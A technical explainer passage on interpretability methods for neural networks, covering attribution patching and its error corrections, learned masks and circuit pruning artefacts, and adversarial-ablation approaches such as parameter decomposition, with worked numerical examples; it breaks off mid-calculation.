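Exact patching needs a separate run of the network for every neuron on every prompt. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) timed it on Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. Patching all 14,336 neurons in one layer took between 53 and 125 seconds per prompt, depending on the task. At that rate, patching all 42 layers would take from 37 minutes to an hour and a half per prompt.

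Attribution patching took about 0.3 seconds per layer. It uses the gradient to estimate every patching effect at once:

estimate = (a′ − a) × ∂M/∂a

Here M is the output score, a is the neuron's current activation and a′ is its replacement. If a′ is zero, the expression is the familiar product of activation and gradient, with the sign reversed.

The estimate treats the output as a straight line between a and a′. Taylor's theorem gives the part that the line leaves out. With δ = a′ − a,

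M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ

The left side is the exact effect of patching, and ∇M·δ is the attribution-patching estimate, so the error is ½ δᵀHδ + Φ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For a single neuron, H and δ are scalars, and the main error term is ½Hδ². The remainder Φ is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L bounds how fast H changes between a and a′.

For example, let M = a³ and patch the activation from 1 to 2. The exact effect is 8 − 1 = 7. The gradient at the start is 3, so the estimate is 3. The Hessian term adds 3, and the remainder is 1. If the patch only goes from 1 to 1.1, the exact effect is 0.331, which splits into 0.3, 0.03 and 0.001. The estimate's error falls from 57 percent of the exact effect to 9 percent.

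### Where the error comes from

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026), two of the same researchers, argue that most of this error arises in the layers after the neuron. A neuron applies a curved function f to its summed input z, and they say earlier corrections considered only this kind of local curve. They measured the curvature of the whole path from z to the model's output in three model families. It exceeded the curvature of f by 2 to 66 times, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction based on f alone gave errors above 750 percent, worse than no correction.

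This comparison may understate the neuron's own role, however. Let u = f(z) be the neuron's output and D(u) the score that the later layers produce from it. The chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = D″(u) f′(z)² + D′(u) f″(z)

The neuron's curvature f″ is multiplied by D′, the slope of the later layers, and Zhang and Wang's local correction leaves that factor out. In their results for Pythia-410M, a small open language model, attribution patching had a median error of 35 percent when they patched the neuron's input z and 4.3 percent when they patched its output u. The later layers are the same in both cases, which suggests that the difference comes from f. For neurons like these, patching the output instead of the input avoids most of the error without extra computation.

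### Detecting and correcting bad estimates

Zhang and Wang's reliability score is the size of the main error term relative to the estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M·δ|)

In the a³ example, R is 1 for the patch from 1 to 2 and 0.1 for the patch from 1 to 1.1. In a test on 3,600 estimates for attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 percent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36 percent of the flagged estimates were that far off. The score is therefore more useful for choosing what to recheck than for rejecting results.

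The second-order correction adds ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate, where δ is the change the patch makes to the activations and H is the Hessian. The full Hessian of a large model would not fit in memory, but computing the product Hδ takes only one extra backward pass, through the gradient calculation. If the patch is too large for one correction, dividing it into K smaller steps and correcting each one reduces the upper bound on the remaining error by a factor of K².

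The benefit of the one-step correction depends heavily on the unit. It reduced the median error by 72 to 90 percent for attention heads and by 56 to 67 percent for neurons patched before f. For neurons patched after f, which matches the usual meaning of "activation", it reduced the error by only 2 to 7 percent because the estimates were already good.

Improvements were often smaller for the five heads with the largest true effects, which matter most in practice. Zhang and Wang measured the errors for these heads as a percentage of the range of true effects. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2, one step cut the error from 18 to 12 percent, and five steps cut it to 3 percent. When Llama-3.1-8B completed factual statements, five steps reduced the error only from 53 to 49 percent. On the Mary and John task in Pythia-410M, one step overshot and raised the error from 22 to 47 percent, while five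 steps reduced it to 18 percent.

One head in GPT-2 shows the practical benefit. Exact patching measured its effect as 0.77, which ranked it 7th of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect as 0.17 and ranked the head 27th, low enough for a researcher to overlook it. The correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 had indicated that the original estimate was suspect.

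A one-step correction still uses derivatives at a single point, so it misses effects that begin some distance away. If y = min(1, h) and a patch moves h from 2 to 0, the output falls by 1, but the gradient and the second derivative at the start are both zero. Attention has a smoother version of this problem. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight α becomes large only after its underlying score has changed by about log(1/α), which is about 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. The gradient at the start gives almost no information about that later increase in the weight.

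### Averaging along the path or correcting with the Hessian

Integrated gradients also accounts for curvature. For a single patch, its path runs from a to a′, and with enough steps the result equals the exact effect. For M = a³ and a patch from 1 to 2, the gradient at the start gives 3, the gradient at the midpoint gives 6.75 and the average over the whole path gives 7.

Zhang and Wang compared their five-step correction with integrated gradients on nine combinations of model and task, allowing each method ten backward passes per attention head. The correction was significantly more accurate on two and statistically tied on seven. Both improvements were small. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2, for example, the error was 2.97 percent against 3.30. Their result on the difficult Pythia-410M task is weak evidence of an advantage. They report an error of 18.0 percent, against 18.5 for a version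 of integrated gradients that used 3.5 times as much computation, but integrated gradients with only ten passes reached 17.3 percent.

The methods differ more clearly in compute time when a model has many heads. For models of 8 billion parameters or more, Zhang and Wang put integrated gradients at about 25 days of GPU time per task and the one-step correction at 2.4 to 28.7 hours. They describe computing one Hessian product for all the heads together. But each entry of that product also includes the component's interactions with every other component, so isolating one component's correction takes a separate product.

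The computational advantage disappeared for individual neurons. In later work with Zheng, the researchers applied both approaches to 256 neurons in each tested layer of Gemma-2-9B and kept the plain estimates for the rest. The results below are for the Mary and John task, with total error given as a share of the total effect.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
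| Exact checks of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One-step Hessian correction | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Four-step Hessian correction | 1.31% | 131.5 |
| Integrated gradients, four points | 1.31% | 73.8 |
| GUIDED-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patching of all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125.2 |

The four-step correction was no more accurate than integrated gradients and took longer than patching every neuron exactly. A few exact checks were more accurate than either method and took a fraction of the time.

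GUIDED-AP, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, also uses exact checks to correct its estimates for neurons it hasn't checked. It first patches 64 neurons drawn evenly from across the range of estimated effects. Errors on one prompt tend to have the same sign, so it adds the sample's median error to the estimate for every unpatched neuron. It then patches 192 more neurons, choosing those with the largest estimates. On three tasks in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative, since a correction based on the median error of the largest estimates alone usually made the results worse.

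### When the shortcut can be trusted

Sun and colleagues tested a gradient shortcut for a different intervention, weight patching, which copies one neuron's weights from an instruction-trained model into its base model. They measured how far this restored an internal signal associated with following the instruction. They then compared the 1,000 neurons ranked highest by exact patching with the 1,000 ranked highest by the gradient estimate, averaging over six tasks.

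| Model | Overlap of top 1,000 neurons | Exact patching | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

In the two larger models, the shortcut missed about half of the neurons that exact patching ranked highest. The models come from different generations of Llama, so size may not be the only reason. For the top 20 attention heads, the two methods' rankings overlapped by 66 to 68 percent in all three models.

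Weight patching also ranked components differently from activation patching. In Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching favoured attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching favoured neurons in the early layers. Sun and colleagues suggest that the early neurons create the signal and the heads gather and route it. A component can therefore matter to a computation even if training stored the relevant ability elsewhere.

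Attribution patching that is accurate on one model may be inaccurate on another. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They patched the output of each layer's attention block, a much larger unit than a neuron. The correlation between attribution patching and exact patching was 0.946 for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for Physical Intelligence's π0.5.

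The estimates for π0.5 were worst when the altered instruction reversed a direction, such as "left" to "right". In four layers, attribution patching predicted almost no effect where exact patching found a strongly negative one. Leaving out the direction changes raised the correlation only to 0.097, so the estimates for other changes were poor too. The two models feed language into their movement networks differently, but they also differ in other ways, and Wulff and Cangelosi do not claim to know the cause.

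Researchers can also use attribution patching to choose a group of neurons and then intervene on them. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, using six language models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each of 46 tasks, they selected the top 0.1 percent of neurons by attribution patching and replaced their activations with values from an altered version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percent on other tasks of the same kind, such as different tests of grammar, and by 2.5 percent on tasks of other kinds. The estimates therefore identified neurons with real and fairly specific effects, even in large models. But this kind of test leaves out neurons whose estimates are wrongly close to zero. Researchers could find how many important neurons attribution patching had missed by applying exact patching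 to a random sample of low-scoring ones.

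## The case for learning the smallest set of neurons that suffices

Changing neurons one at a time, or ranking them by individual scores, misses those that matter only in combination. Some researchers therefore attach a mask value to every neuron and adjust all the values together. They look for the smallest set of neurons that preserves the output, or the smallest set whose removal destroys it. Learned masks have produced very compact circuits, even in large language models. But because the optimiser searches so many combinations, it may find one that produces the right output in a way the full network never does.

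### Two objectives

Fong and Vedaldi set out both versions of the problem for regions of an image. Every pixel gets a mask value m between 0 (fully deleted) and 1 (kept). Deleting a pixel means replacing it with a constant colour, random noise or a heavily blurred version of the picture. If f(m) is the classifier's score for the correct class under mask m, the two objectives are:

Deletion: minimise λ Σ (1 − mᵢ) + f(m)

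Preservation: minimise λ Σ mᵢ − f(m)

The first term in each charges a price λ for every pixel deleted or kept, and the second rewards a low or high score. The same formulas work for neurons if each mᵢ multiplies an activation. Gradient descent then searches for the best mask:

1. Choose a starting mask and apply it.
2. Run the network and compute the objective.
3. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to every mask value, using one backward pass.
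4. Move each mask value a small step in the direction that lowers the objective, keeping it between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. Fong and Vedaldi used 300 rounds.

In the earlier network y = min(1, h1 + h2), with both activations at 1 and λ = 0.1, the deletion objective is 1 if both neurons are kept, 1.1 if one is deleted and 0.2 if both are deleted. The mask that minimises it deletes both neurons, so it identifies the redundant pair that single ablations miss.

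However, gradient descent may not reach that mask. If it starts with both neurons fully kept, slightly reducing either mask value leaves y at 1 and increases the penalty, so the mask never changes. Fong and Vedaldi avoid this kind of problem by starting from a mask that already removes 99 percent of the score.

The preservation search has a different problem. It lowers both mask values together and stops at 0.5 each, which gives the same penalty as keeping one neuron whole. These fractional values don't select a set of neurons, so later methods push mask values towards 0 or 1.

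### Swirls on a cup and marks in the sky

When Fong and Vedaldi optimised the deletion objective, they often got masks that fooled the classifier without removing the object. They give two examples with GoogLeNet, an image classifier that had recognised both original pictures with high confidence.

In a picture of a cup, the optimiser added intricate swirls along the rim, when the mask should have deleted the cup or some essential part of it. The classifier no longer recognised the picture. This mask combined constant colour, noise and blur. In a picture of a pole against the sky, the mask used only a constant colour. It left the pole in place and added sharp, unnatural marks to the sky, and the classifier did not recognise that picture either.

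Both masks exploit the weakness behind adversarial examples, since a fine pattern of edges can lower the score with less change to the image than deleting an object. Fong and Vedaldi argue that such pictures almost never occur in normal use, so they reveal little about how the classifier usually recognises a cup. Constant colour and noise cause this problem more than blur does because they create sharp contrasts.

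Their revised objective is:

minimise λ₁ Σ (1 − mᵢ) + λ₂ Σ |∇mᵢ|^β + E[f(m, τ)]

The first term still limits the size of the deletion. The second penalises differences between neighbouring mask values, written ∇m. With β = 3, a sudden change from 1 to 0 adds a penalty of 1, while the same change spread over ten equal steps adds only 10 × 0.1³ = 0.01. The second term therefore penalises masks with swirls and sharp edges more than smooth ones.

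The third term replaces the score with its average over random shifts τ of up to three pixels between the mask and the image. A pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the rim of the cup will fail at most shifts, while a mask that covers the whole cup will still work. Like averaging predictions over noise, this limits what an optimiser can gain from very fine changes.

The last remedy limits the mask's resolution. The optimiser adjusts a grid of only 28 × 28 values, which the method enlarges eightfold in each direction and blurs before applying it. These 784 values are too few to draw fine patterns on an image of 50,176 pixels. Fong and Vedaldi also used blur as the default way to delete pixels.

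The smoothness penalty alone was not enough. The mask that marked the sky already had this penalty, with the same λ₂ and β as the final method.

To check that the new masks did not depend on fine detail, Fong and Vedaldi blurred them further, turned them into simple on-off shapes and applied them to 5,000 images. The classifier's scores fell quickly whether they deleted the selected region with blur, noise or a constant colour, although they had learned the masks with blur alone. The masks also showed that the classifier relied more on a spoon than on the jar to recognise "chocolate sauce", apparently because its training pictures contained more spoons than jars. Because the remedies favour large, smooth regions, the method performs poorly on very small objects.

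### From pixels to channels

Two of these remedies depend on pixels having neighbours. The channels in a layer have no natural order, so a smooth or low-resolution mask over them has no clear meaning. Researchers who moved from pixels to neurons therefore lost some of the protection against artefacts.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, made this change while fixing another problem with the original objective. Its result depends on λ, which sets how much score one pixel is worth, and there is no obvious way to choose that value. They instead fix the number of pixels or channels to keep and find the mask of that size with the highest score. They repeat this for several sizes and choose the smallest mask whose score matches the original image's.

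To enforce the size, they sort the mask values and compare them with a list of zeros followed by the required number of ones:

R(m) = ‖sort(m) − (0, …, 0, 1, …, 1)‖²

A large penalty on R also pushes the mask values towards 0 and 1. For example, when the method must keep one of two neurons, a mask of (0.5, 0.5) has a penalty of 0.5 and a mask of (1, 0) has none.

For channels, the mask multiplies each activation map in a chosen layer, and the rest of the network runs as usual. In one example, 25 of the 528 channels in a GoogLeNet layer were enough to match the original class score. Twenty channels were not enough, and the search tried no number in between. Fong and colleagues found that a classifier tends to be more accurate on classes whose images consistently rely on the same channel.

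Their method rewards the highest score, which is not always the score closest to the original. In a picture of a porcupine, keeping about 15 percent of the image produced a higher score than keeping all of it. A mask can therefore raise the score by deleting evidence against a class, even if the network normally uses that evidence.

### When pruning selects inactive neurons

Matching the original output removes the incentive to exceed it. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, look for a mask M that does this for a single image:

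minimise |f(x, M) − f(x)|, keeping at most κ neurons

A "neuron" here is one activation at one position in the image, not a whole channel. In two ImageNet classifiers, about half of these neurons could be removed without changing the output. Many of those removed probably already had a ReLU output of zero.

This objective covers neurons jointly, but their solution scores each neuron separately, by the absolute value of its activation times its gradient, and removes those with the lowest scores. This would make both neurons in y = min(1, h1 + h2) look safe to remove.

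Two years later, in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, several of the same researchers pointed out a problem with the pruning objective (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021). Deleting one neuron can switch on another that was inactive on the original input. Suppose g = 1, h = max(0, 1 − 2g) and y = g + h. In the full network, h is 0 and y is 1, so all of the output comes from g. If a mask deletes g, h rises to 1 and y stays at 1. Keeping only h therefore reproduces the output as well as keeping only g, and the pruning objective scores the two masks equally.

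To show that this can happen in a real network, they wrote a greedy algorithm to find such solutions. It repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring active neuron and recalculates the scores, but never removes an inactive one. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet pictures. When the algorithm kept 10 percent of the neurons, about 69 percent of those had been inactive on the original picture.

The objective permits that figure, but an ordinary search would not necessarily produce it. Khakzar and colleagues also tested an existing method that learns a continuous gate for each neuron. When every gate started at 1, about 8 percent of the neurons it selected had originally been inactive. When the gates started at random values, the selection moved further from the originally active neurons. The gates' starting values can therefore affect which neurons appear important, even though they are not part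 of the objective.

They then generated images that maximised the output through each selected set of neurons alone. For a photograph of figs, sets chosen by pruning mostly produced noise, although starting the gates at 1 gave better results. Sets chosen by integrated gradients produced recognisable figs.

Khakzar and colleagues treat inactive neurons as irrelevant because their Shapley value is zero. This is true if removing a neuron means setting it to zero. If removing it means setting it to its average activation, an activation of zero can carry information, for example when the neuron is active on most other inputs.

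### Learning circuits in language models

Language-model researchers use similar masks to find circuits. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) mask the connections, or edges, between attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, so their method does not score individual neurons.

It needs a second prompt that changes the answer, as activation patching does. The input to component i becomes:

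Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ]

Here yⱼ is the output of an earlier component j on the real prompt, ỹⱼ is its output on the altered prompt, and zⱼᵢ is the mask value for the edge between components j and i. An edge carries the real value when z = 1 and the altered value when z = 0. Gradient descent minimises the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's, while a penalty gradually forces more edges out of the circuit. At the end, the method rounds every mask value to 0 or 1.

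Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on GPT-2 small, using sentences like the Mary and John example. ACDC tests edges one at a time and removes those with little effect. EAP ranks edges by attribution patching. Each method removed about 96.6 percent of the edges. A lower KL divergence is better.

| Method | KL divergence, 400 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
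|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.88 | 11.3 hours | not run | not run |
| EAP | 3.66 | 43 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.22 | 49 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

These results support optimising over all components together. Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers. Those circuits were known in advance because researchers had compiled the transformers from programs.

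The method also works on much larger models. CodeLlama-13B, Meta's programming model, has about 3.9 million edges at this level of detail. On a task that asks whether a logical expression is true or false, a circuit of 1,041 edges reached 79 percent accuracy, compared with 82 percent for the full model, and matched the full model's answer 90 percent of the time. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs.

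However, repeated searches find different circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small from 12 random starting points for each of three tasks. The circuits were similarly sparse and matched the model about equally well. For most pairs, 50 to 70 percent of the edges that appeared in either circuit appeared in both, so two circuits of the same size would share about 67 to 82 percent of their edges. The rest may be interchangeable. If so, the smallest sufficient set is not unique, and an edge's absence from one circuit does not show that the model ignores it.

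As a further check, they removed each of the circuit's edges in turn, once from the circuit and once from the full model. Edges that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit. But because they tested only edges in the circuit, the check could not reveal important edges the search had left out. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that a circuit can misrepresent the model's computation even when its outputs match the model's perfectly.

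### Training models to have small circuits

Another approach is to train models whose circuits are easier to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

They then pruned each model for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. Their masks cover small units called nodes, which include individual neurons and single channels of attention heads. Each node has an adjustable number, and the circuit includes the node if that number is positive. This all-or-nothing rule has no useful gradient, so the optimiser uses the gradient of a smooth S-shaped curve in its place. The objective is:

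minimise task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

The constant c sets the penalty for each node. Pruning fixes every discarded node at its mean activation over the training data. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent.

At the same task loss, circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model of similar ability. Learning masks produced much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by attribution. The quotation-mark circuit has only 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another encodes which type it is, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

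Gao and colleagues found that ablating a circuit severely damaged the model's performance on that circuit's task, so the circuits contained necessary components. They also used a circuit for closing nested lists to predict a mistake. The circuit averages a signal from opening brackets over the whole text, which suggested that a long list would dilute the signal. The full model did fail on longer lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. They would have been unlikely to predict this from a circuit that existed only in the pruned network.

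The replacement value also affects which parts of a circuit the search can find. One task asks whether a variable holds a set or a string, and the two prompts in each pair use the same variable name. So when the replacement values come from the paired prompt, the search can omit the components that copy the name, whereas with mean ablation the circuit must include them. Gao and colleagues found that the circuits they got from paired prompts scored well but were less complete.

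They acknowledge that mean ablation is a weak test of faithfulness. If a node is irrelevant, replacing its activation with any value it takes in training should do no harm, but they found this stricter test much harder to satisfy with their early circuits. They argue that mean ablation should still rarely make a circuit look better than it is, because unusual activations usually damage performance.

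That argument holds for ablations chosen without regard to their effect, but a pruning algorithm searches for the rare combinations of ablations that help. Gao and colleagues ran 256 pruning attempts for each model and task to tune the settings, then rescaled and shifted the circuit's outputs to improve its loss.

### Testing the circuits on a nonsense task

A learned mask can create an ability that the full network lacks. Suppose two neurons, h1 and h2, both equal 1 when a sentence contains a male name and 0 otherwise, and the output is y = h1 − h2. The output is always 0, so it contains no information about gender. A mask that deletes h2 gives y = h1, which perfectly identifies sentences that contain a male name.

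Researchers had already found that image networks with random, untrained weights can perform well on vision tasks when the only training is choosing a mask. There are many possible masks, since there are about 10⁵⁷ ways to pick 30 nodes from just 1,000.

A researcher who replicated the weight-sparse method in early 2026 found the same problem in language models trained on simple stories. One task was to continue phrases such as "when Rita went to the shop," with "he" or "she". The researcher changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95 percent accuracy. The original task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

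The circuits for real tasks also worked differently from the full model. In the full model, an attention head attended from the end of the phrase back to the name. One pruned circuit omitted this important step. It had lost the nodes that directed the attention, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still gave the right pronoun because its remaining nodes were active almost only on names.

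Some nodes changed their role after pruning. In the pruned circuit for predicting a sentence's final punctuation, one node responded almost only to questions. In the full model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question. Interpreting this node from the pruned circuit would therefore lead to a wrong conclusion about the original model.

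The last test measured whether the circuits generalise like the model. In each prompt, one person did something and a second person urged "him" or "her", meaning the first person. All the examples used for pruning named one man and one woman, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by using the first person's gender or the opposite of the second person's. Only the first strategy works when both people have the same gender.

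The full model was right on 89 percent of mixed-gender prompts and 81 percent of same-gender prompts, so it could not have relied only on the second strategy. The researcher ran the pruning algorithm 100 times with different random seeds and kept the 77 circuits that reached the target loss. Many of these circuits assigned almost no probability to the right answer on same-gender prompts, so a low loss on the pruning examples did not ensure that a circuit used the model's strategy.

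### The layer-norm loophole

Part of the problem may come from layer normalisation, which rescales a model's activations to a standard size before the final prediction. Deleting most nodes makes the remaining activations smaller, so normalisation enlarges them more than it would in the full model.

For example, suppose ten nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the correct answer, for a total of 1, and everything else adds up to 10 in an unrelated direction. After rescaling to length 1, the part pointing towards the answer is 1/√(1² + 10²), or about 0.10. Suppose pruning then keeps one of the ten nodes and reduces the unrelated part to 0.5. After rescaling, the part pointing towards the answer is 0.1/√(0.1² + 0.5²), or about 0.20. The pruned circuit contributes a tenth as much in the right direction but has about twice the effect on the prediction.

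The replication closed this loophole by recording the rescaling factors in the full model and using the same factors in the pruned one. Circuits then needed many more nodes to reach the same loss, which suggests that the loophole had made the earlier circuits look too small.

With fixed factors, circuits from a larger model (width 3,072) generalised better to same-gender prompts, but those from a smaller model (width 1,024) generalised worse. The pruning settings may explain some of this difference, because all 100 runs for a given model and task shared one set of tuned settings.

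### What the failures imply for learned masks

In the method's defence, the nonsense task needed about three times as many nodes as the real one, so circuit size does give some information about what the model has learned, even though a small circuit can still be misleading. The replication also used zero ablation, because it usually gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. The researcher later suggested that mean ablation might have been more faithful, although it needed about 100 nodes even to choose between "he" and "she".

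The pruning algorithm, rather than sparse training, may also be at fault. The replication found smaller circuits in weight-sparse models on the pronoun tasks, but less consistently on the punctuation task. A stricter search could ablate random or adversarially chosen combinations of the discarded nodes. Comparing sparse and ordinary models with such a search would show how much of the 16-fold difference comes from the models themselves.

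## The case for requiring importance to survive adversarial ablation

The pruned circuits followed a made-up pronoun rule only while the discarded nodes stayed switched off. Some researchers therefore apply a stricter rule, that removing any selection of the unimportant components, completely or partly, must leave the output unchanged. Nobody can test every selection, so they use an optimiser to search for the most damaging one. So far they have scored pieces of weight matrices instead of neurons, and their main evidence comes from one small language model.

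### Two neurons that cancel

Suppose a network's output is y = h0 + 5h1 − 5h2 and all three activations are 1, so y is 1. Deleting h1 and h2 together leaves y at 1, so a search for the smallest sufficient set would keep only h0. But deleting h1 alone changes y to −4, and deleting h2 alone changes it to 6.

Random ablation can reveal the problem, but only if the researcher averages the right quantity. Multiply h1 and h2 by independent masks m1 and m2, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1:

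y = 1 + 5(m1 − m2)

The masks have the same average, so the average prediction is exactly 1, which matches the original output, but most individual predictions are wrong. A uniform mask has a variance of 1/12, so y has a variance of 25 × (1/12 + 1/12), or about 4.17, and a root-mean-square error of about 2.04. The worst error is 5, which occurs when one neuron is fully present and the other is fully removed.

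For squared error, these quantities are related as follows:

average loss = (error of the average prediction)² + variance of the predictions

In the example this is 0 + 4.17. Averaging the predictions first discards the variance, which is the only sign of the cancellation, while averaging the losses keeps it. KL divergence behaves similarly, since the divergence for the averaged prediction is never greater than the average divergence for the separate predictions. Averaging predictions over noise removes small fluctuations in a network's output, but here it makes two influential neurons look irrelevant.

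Even the average loss can fail to reveal a cancellation spread over many neurons. If we replace the single pair with n pairs, each with weights 5/n and −5/n, the worst error is still 5, but the root-mean-square error under random masks is 5/√(6n), which is 0.20 for 100 pairs and 0.02 for 10,000. Someone who tested only random masks would conclude that these neurons hardly matter. An optimiser can find the damaging combination in a few steps, because the gradient shows which way to move every mask.

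### The stricter rule

The formal version gives each component c an importance g_c between 0 and 1, and uses it to set the lowest value that the component's mask can take:

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) × r_c

r_c can be any number from 0 to 1. If g_c is 1, the mask is always 1, so the component stays. If g_c is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 (fully removed) to 1 (fully present). The rule requires the output to stay approximately the same for every choice of r values.

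Testing a circuit with the supposedly unimportant neurons fully on matters as much as testing it with them removed. In the earlier network y = h1 − h2, deleting h2 created a detector of male names that the full network lacked. Under the stricter rule, a circuit that keeps h1 and leaves out h2 must also work when h2 is switched back on. It fails because y is then always 0.

The rule also handles redundancy. In the saturated network y = min(1, h1 + h2), the two neurons cannot both be unimportant, but marking just one as important is enough, since y then stays at 1 whatever happens to the other. The rule gives no reason to choose h1 over h2, so the network may still use a neuron with zero importance.

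The network gives the same answer on this input without the cancelling pair, and an explanation that leaves the pair out is shorter, so one might object that the pair is unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that explanations of single inputs should combine into an explanation of the whole network, and that a weaker rule allows explanations that cannot be combined this way.

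### The lookup-table argument

The argument starts from a deliberately useless way of splitting up a network's weights. Each input gets its own component, which produces the right output on that input and is marked as important only on that input. One leftover component is then added so that the total equals the network's real weights.

For example, the network y = 2x has a single weight of 2. Given the inputs 1, 2 and 3, we can split that weight into three components of 2 each, one per input, and a leftover of −4, which add up to the original weight. On each input, keeping only that input's component gives the right answer, so this decomposition passes any test that removes all the unimportant components together. But it is only a list of inputs and answers. In a larger network, someone could build such a list without looking at the weights, and it would give no information about other inputs.

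The list fails the stricter rule because, on input 1, leaving the second component in place raises the total weight to 4 and the output from 2 to 4. A single component with a weight of 2 that is important on all three inputs passes.

The rule also lets researchers combine explanations from different inputs. Suppose one set of components explains the output on one input and a second set explains the output on another. Any component that appears only in the second set is unimportant on the first input, so including it there does not disrupt the output. The two sets together should therefore reproduce both outputs, and researchers could in principle merge many such sets to explain a whole skill.

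Whether a cancelling pair counts as important still depends on how the researcher divides the network. If 5h1 − 5h2 is treated as one component, removing it changes nothing, so it is unimportant on this input. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own method, which tests small pieces separately even when several belong to one larger mechanism. This makes the test stricter than it needs to be.

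### Why the units are pieces of weight matrices

The methods that apply this rule score parameter subcomponents, not neurons. A weight matrix W turns the activations of one layer into inputs for the next, and the methods write it as a sum of simple matrices:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Each term is a rank-one matrix built from two lists of numbers. V_c determines what the term reads from the incoming activations, and U_c determines what it adds to the next layer. If V_c is (3, 1), U_c is (1, 2) and the incoming activations are (1, 1), the term reads 3 + 1 = 4 and adds (4, 8). If the activations are (1, −3) instead, it reads 0 and adds nothing. A network therefore doesn't use all of its weights on every input.

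Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, accept that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate, but object that it is needlessly long and that its units mix unrelated roles. One computation may be spread over many neurons and several layers, and one neuron may take part in several computations. One of their test networks computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons, so a neuron-by-neuron description could not give each function its own unit.

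Bushnaq and colleagues add that removing part of the weights avoids having to choose a replacement activation. This is only partly true, because deleting a subcomponent has the same effect as setting the number it reads to zero. However, the training looks for subcomponents that can be removed without harm when they are unimportant.

Neurons are already part of the network, but an optimiser has to learn the subcomponents, so a wrong result can come from errors in the subcomponents as well as in their importance scores.

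### From gradient scores to random masks

Braun and colleagues' method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), does not yet apply the stricter rule. Each of its components is as large as the whole network, and training uses three losses:

- Faithfulness is the mean squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components.
- Minimality is the difference between the network's output and the output of only the k components with the highest attribution scores on that input.
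- Simplicity is a penalty on components that use more independent directions in the weight matrices than they need.

APD estimates attribution scores from gradients, since computing exact scores would take far too many runs. For the minimality loss, it then tests only one combination of ablations per input, removing every component outside the top k.

APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with a small error. When the neurons of the 100-function network were split across two layers, more of the components covered two functions instead of one. Braun and colleagues say the method needed extensive tuning and was suitable only for toy models. They suspect the gradients are one cause, because of the saturation problem. They also sometimes trained hidden activations to match the original network's, because the components could otherwise learn to produce the same outputs by a different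 computation.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* introduced a successor, SPD, that dropped the gradients and the fixed number k. It uses rank-one subcomponents, which take much less memory, and trains a small network for each one to predict its importance g on each input. Training draws each mask at random between g and 1 and penalises any change in the output. Because the masks differ from step to step, any combination of ablations can come up.

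SPD keeps the faithfulness loss and adds three others:

- The random-mask loss is the difference between the original output and the output under random masks, computed for each set of masks and then averaged.
- The layerwise loss is the same difference when the masks apply to one weight matrix at a time, which gives a less noisy training signal.
- The importance penalty is the sum of g^p over all subcomponents, for a chosen power p above 0. Without it, the method could call everything important and reproduce the network perfectly.

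The cancelling neurons show how these losses work against each other. Keep h0, give h1 and h2 the same importance g, and set a penalty of 0.1 × g for each. The average squared error under random masks is 4.17 × (1 − g)², so the total is:

4.17 × (1 − g)² + 0.2 × g

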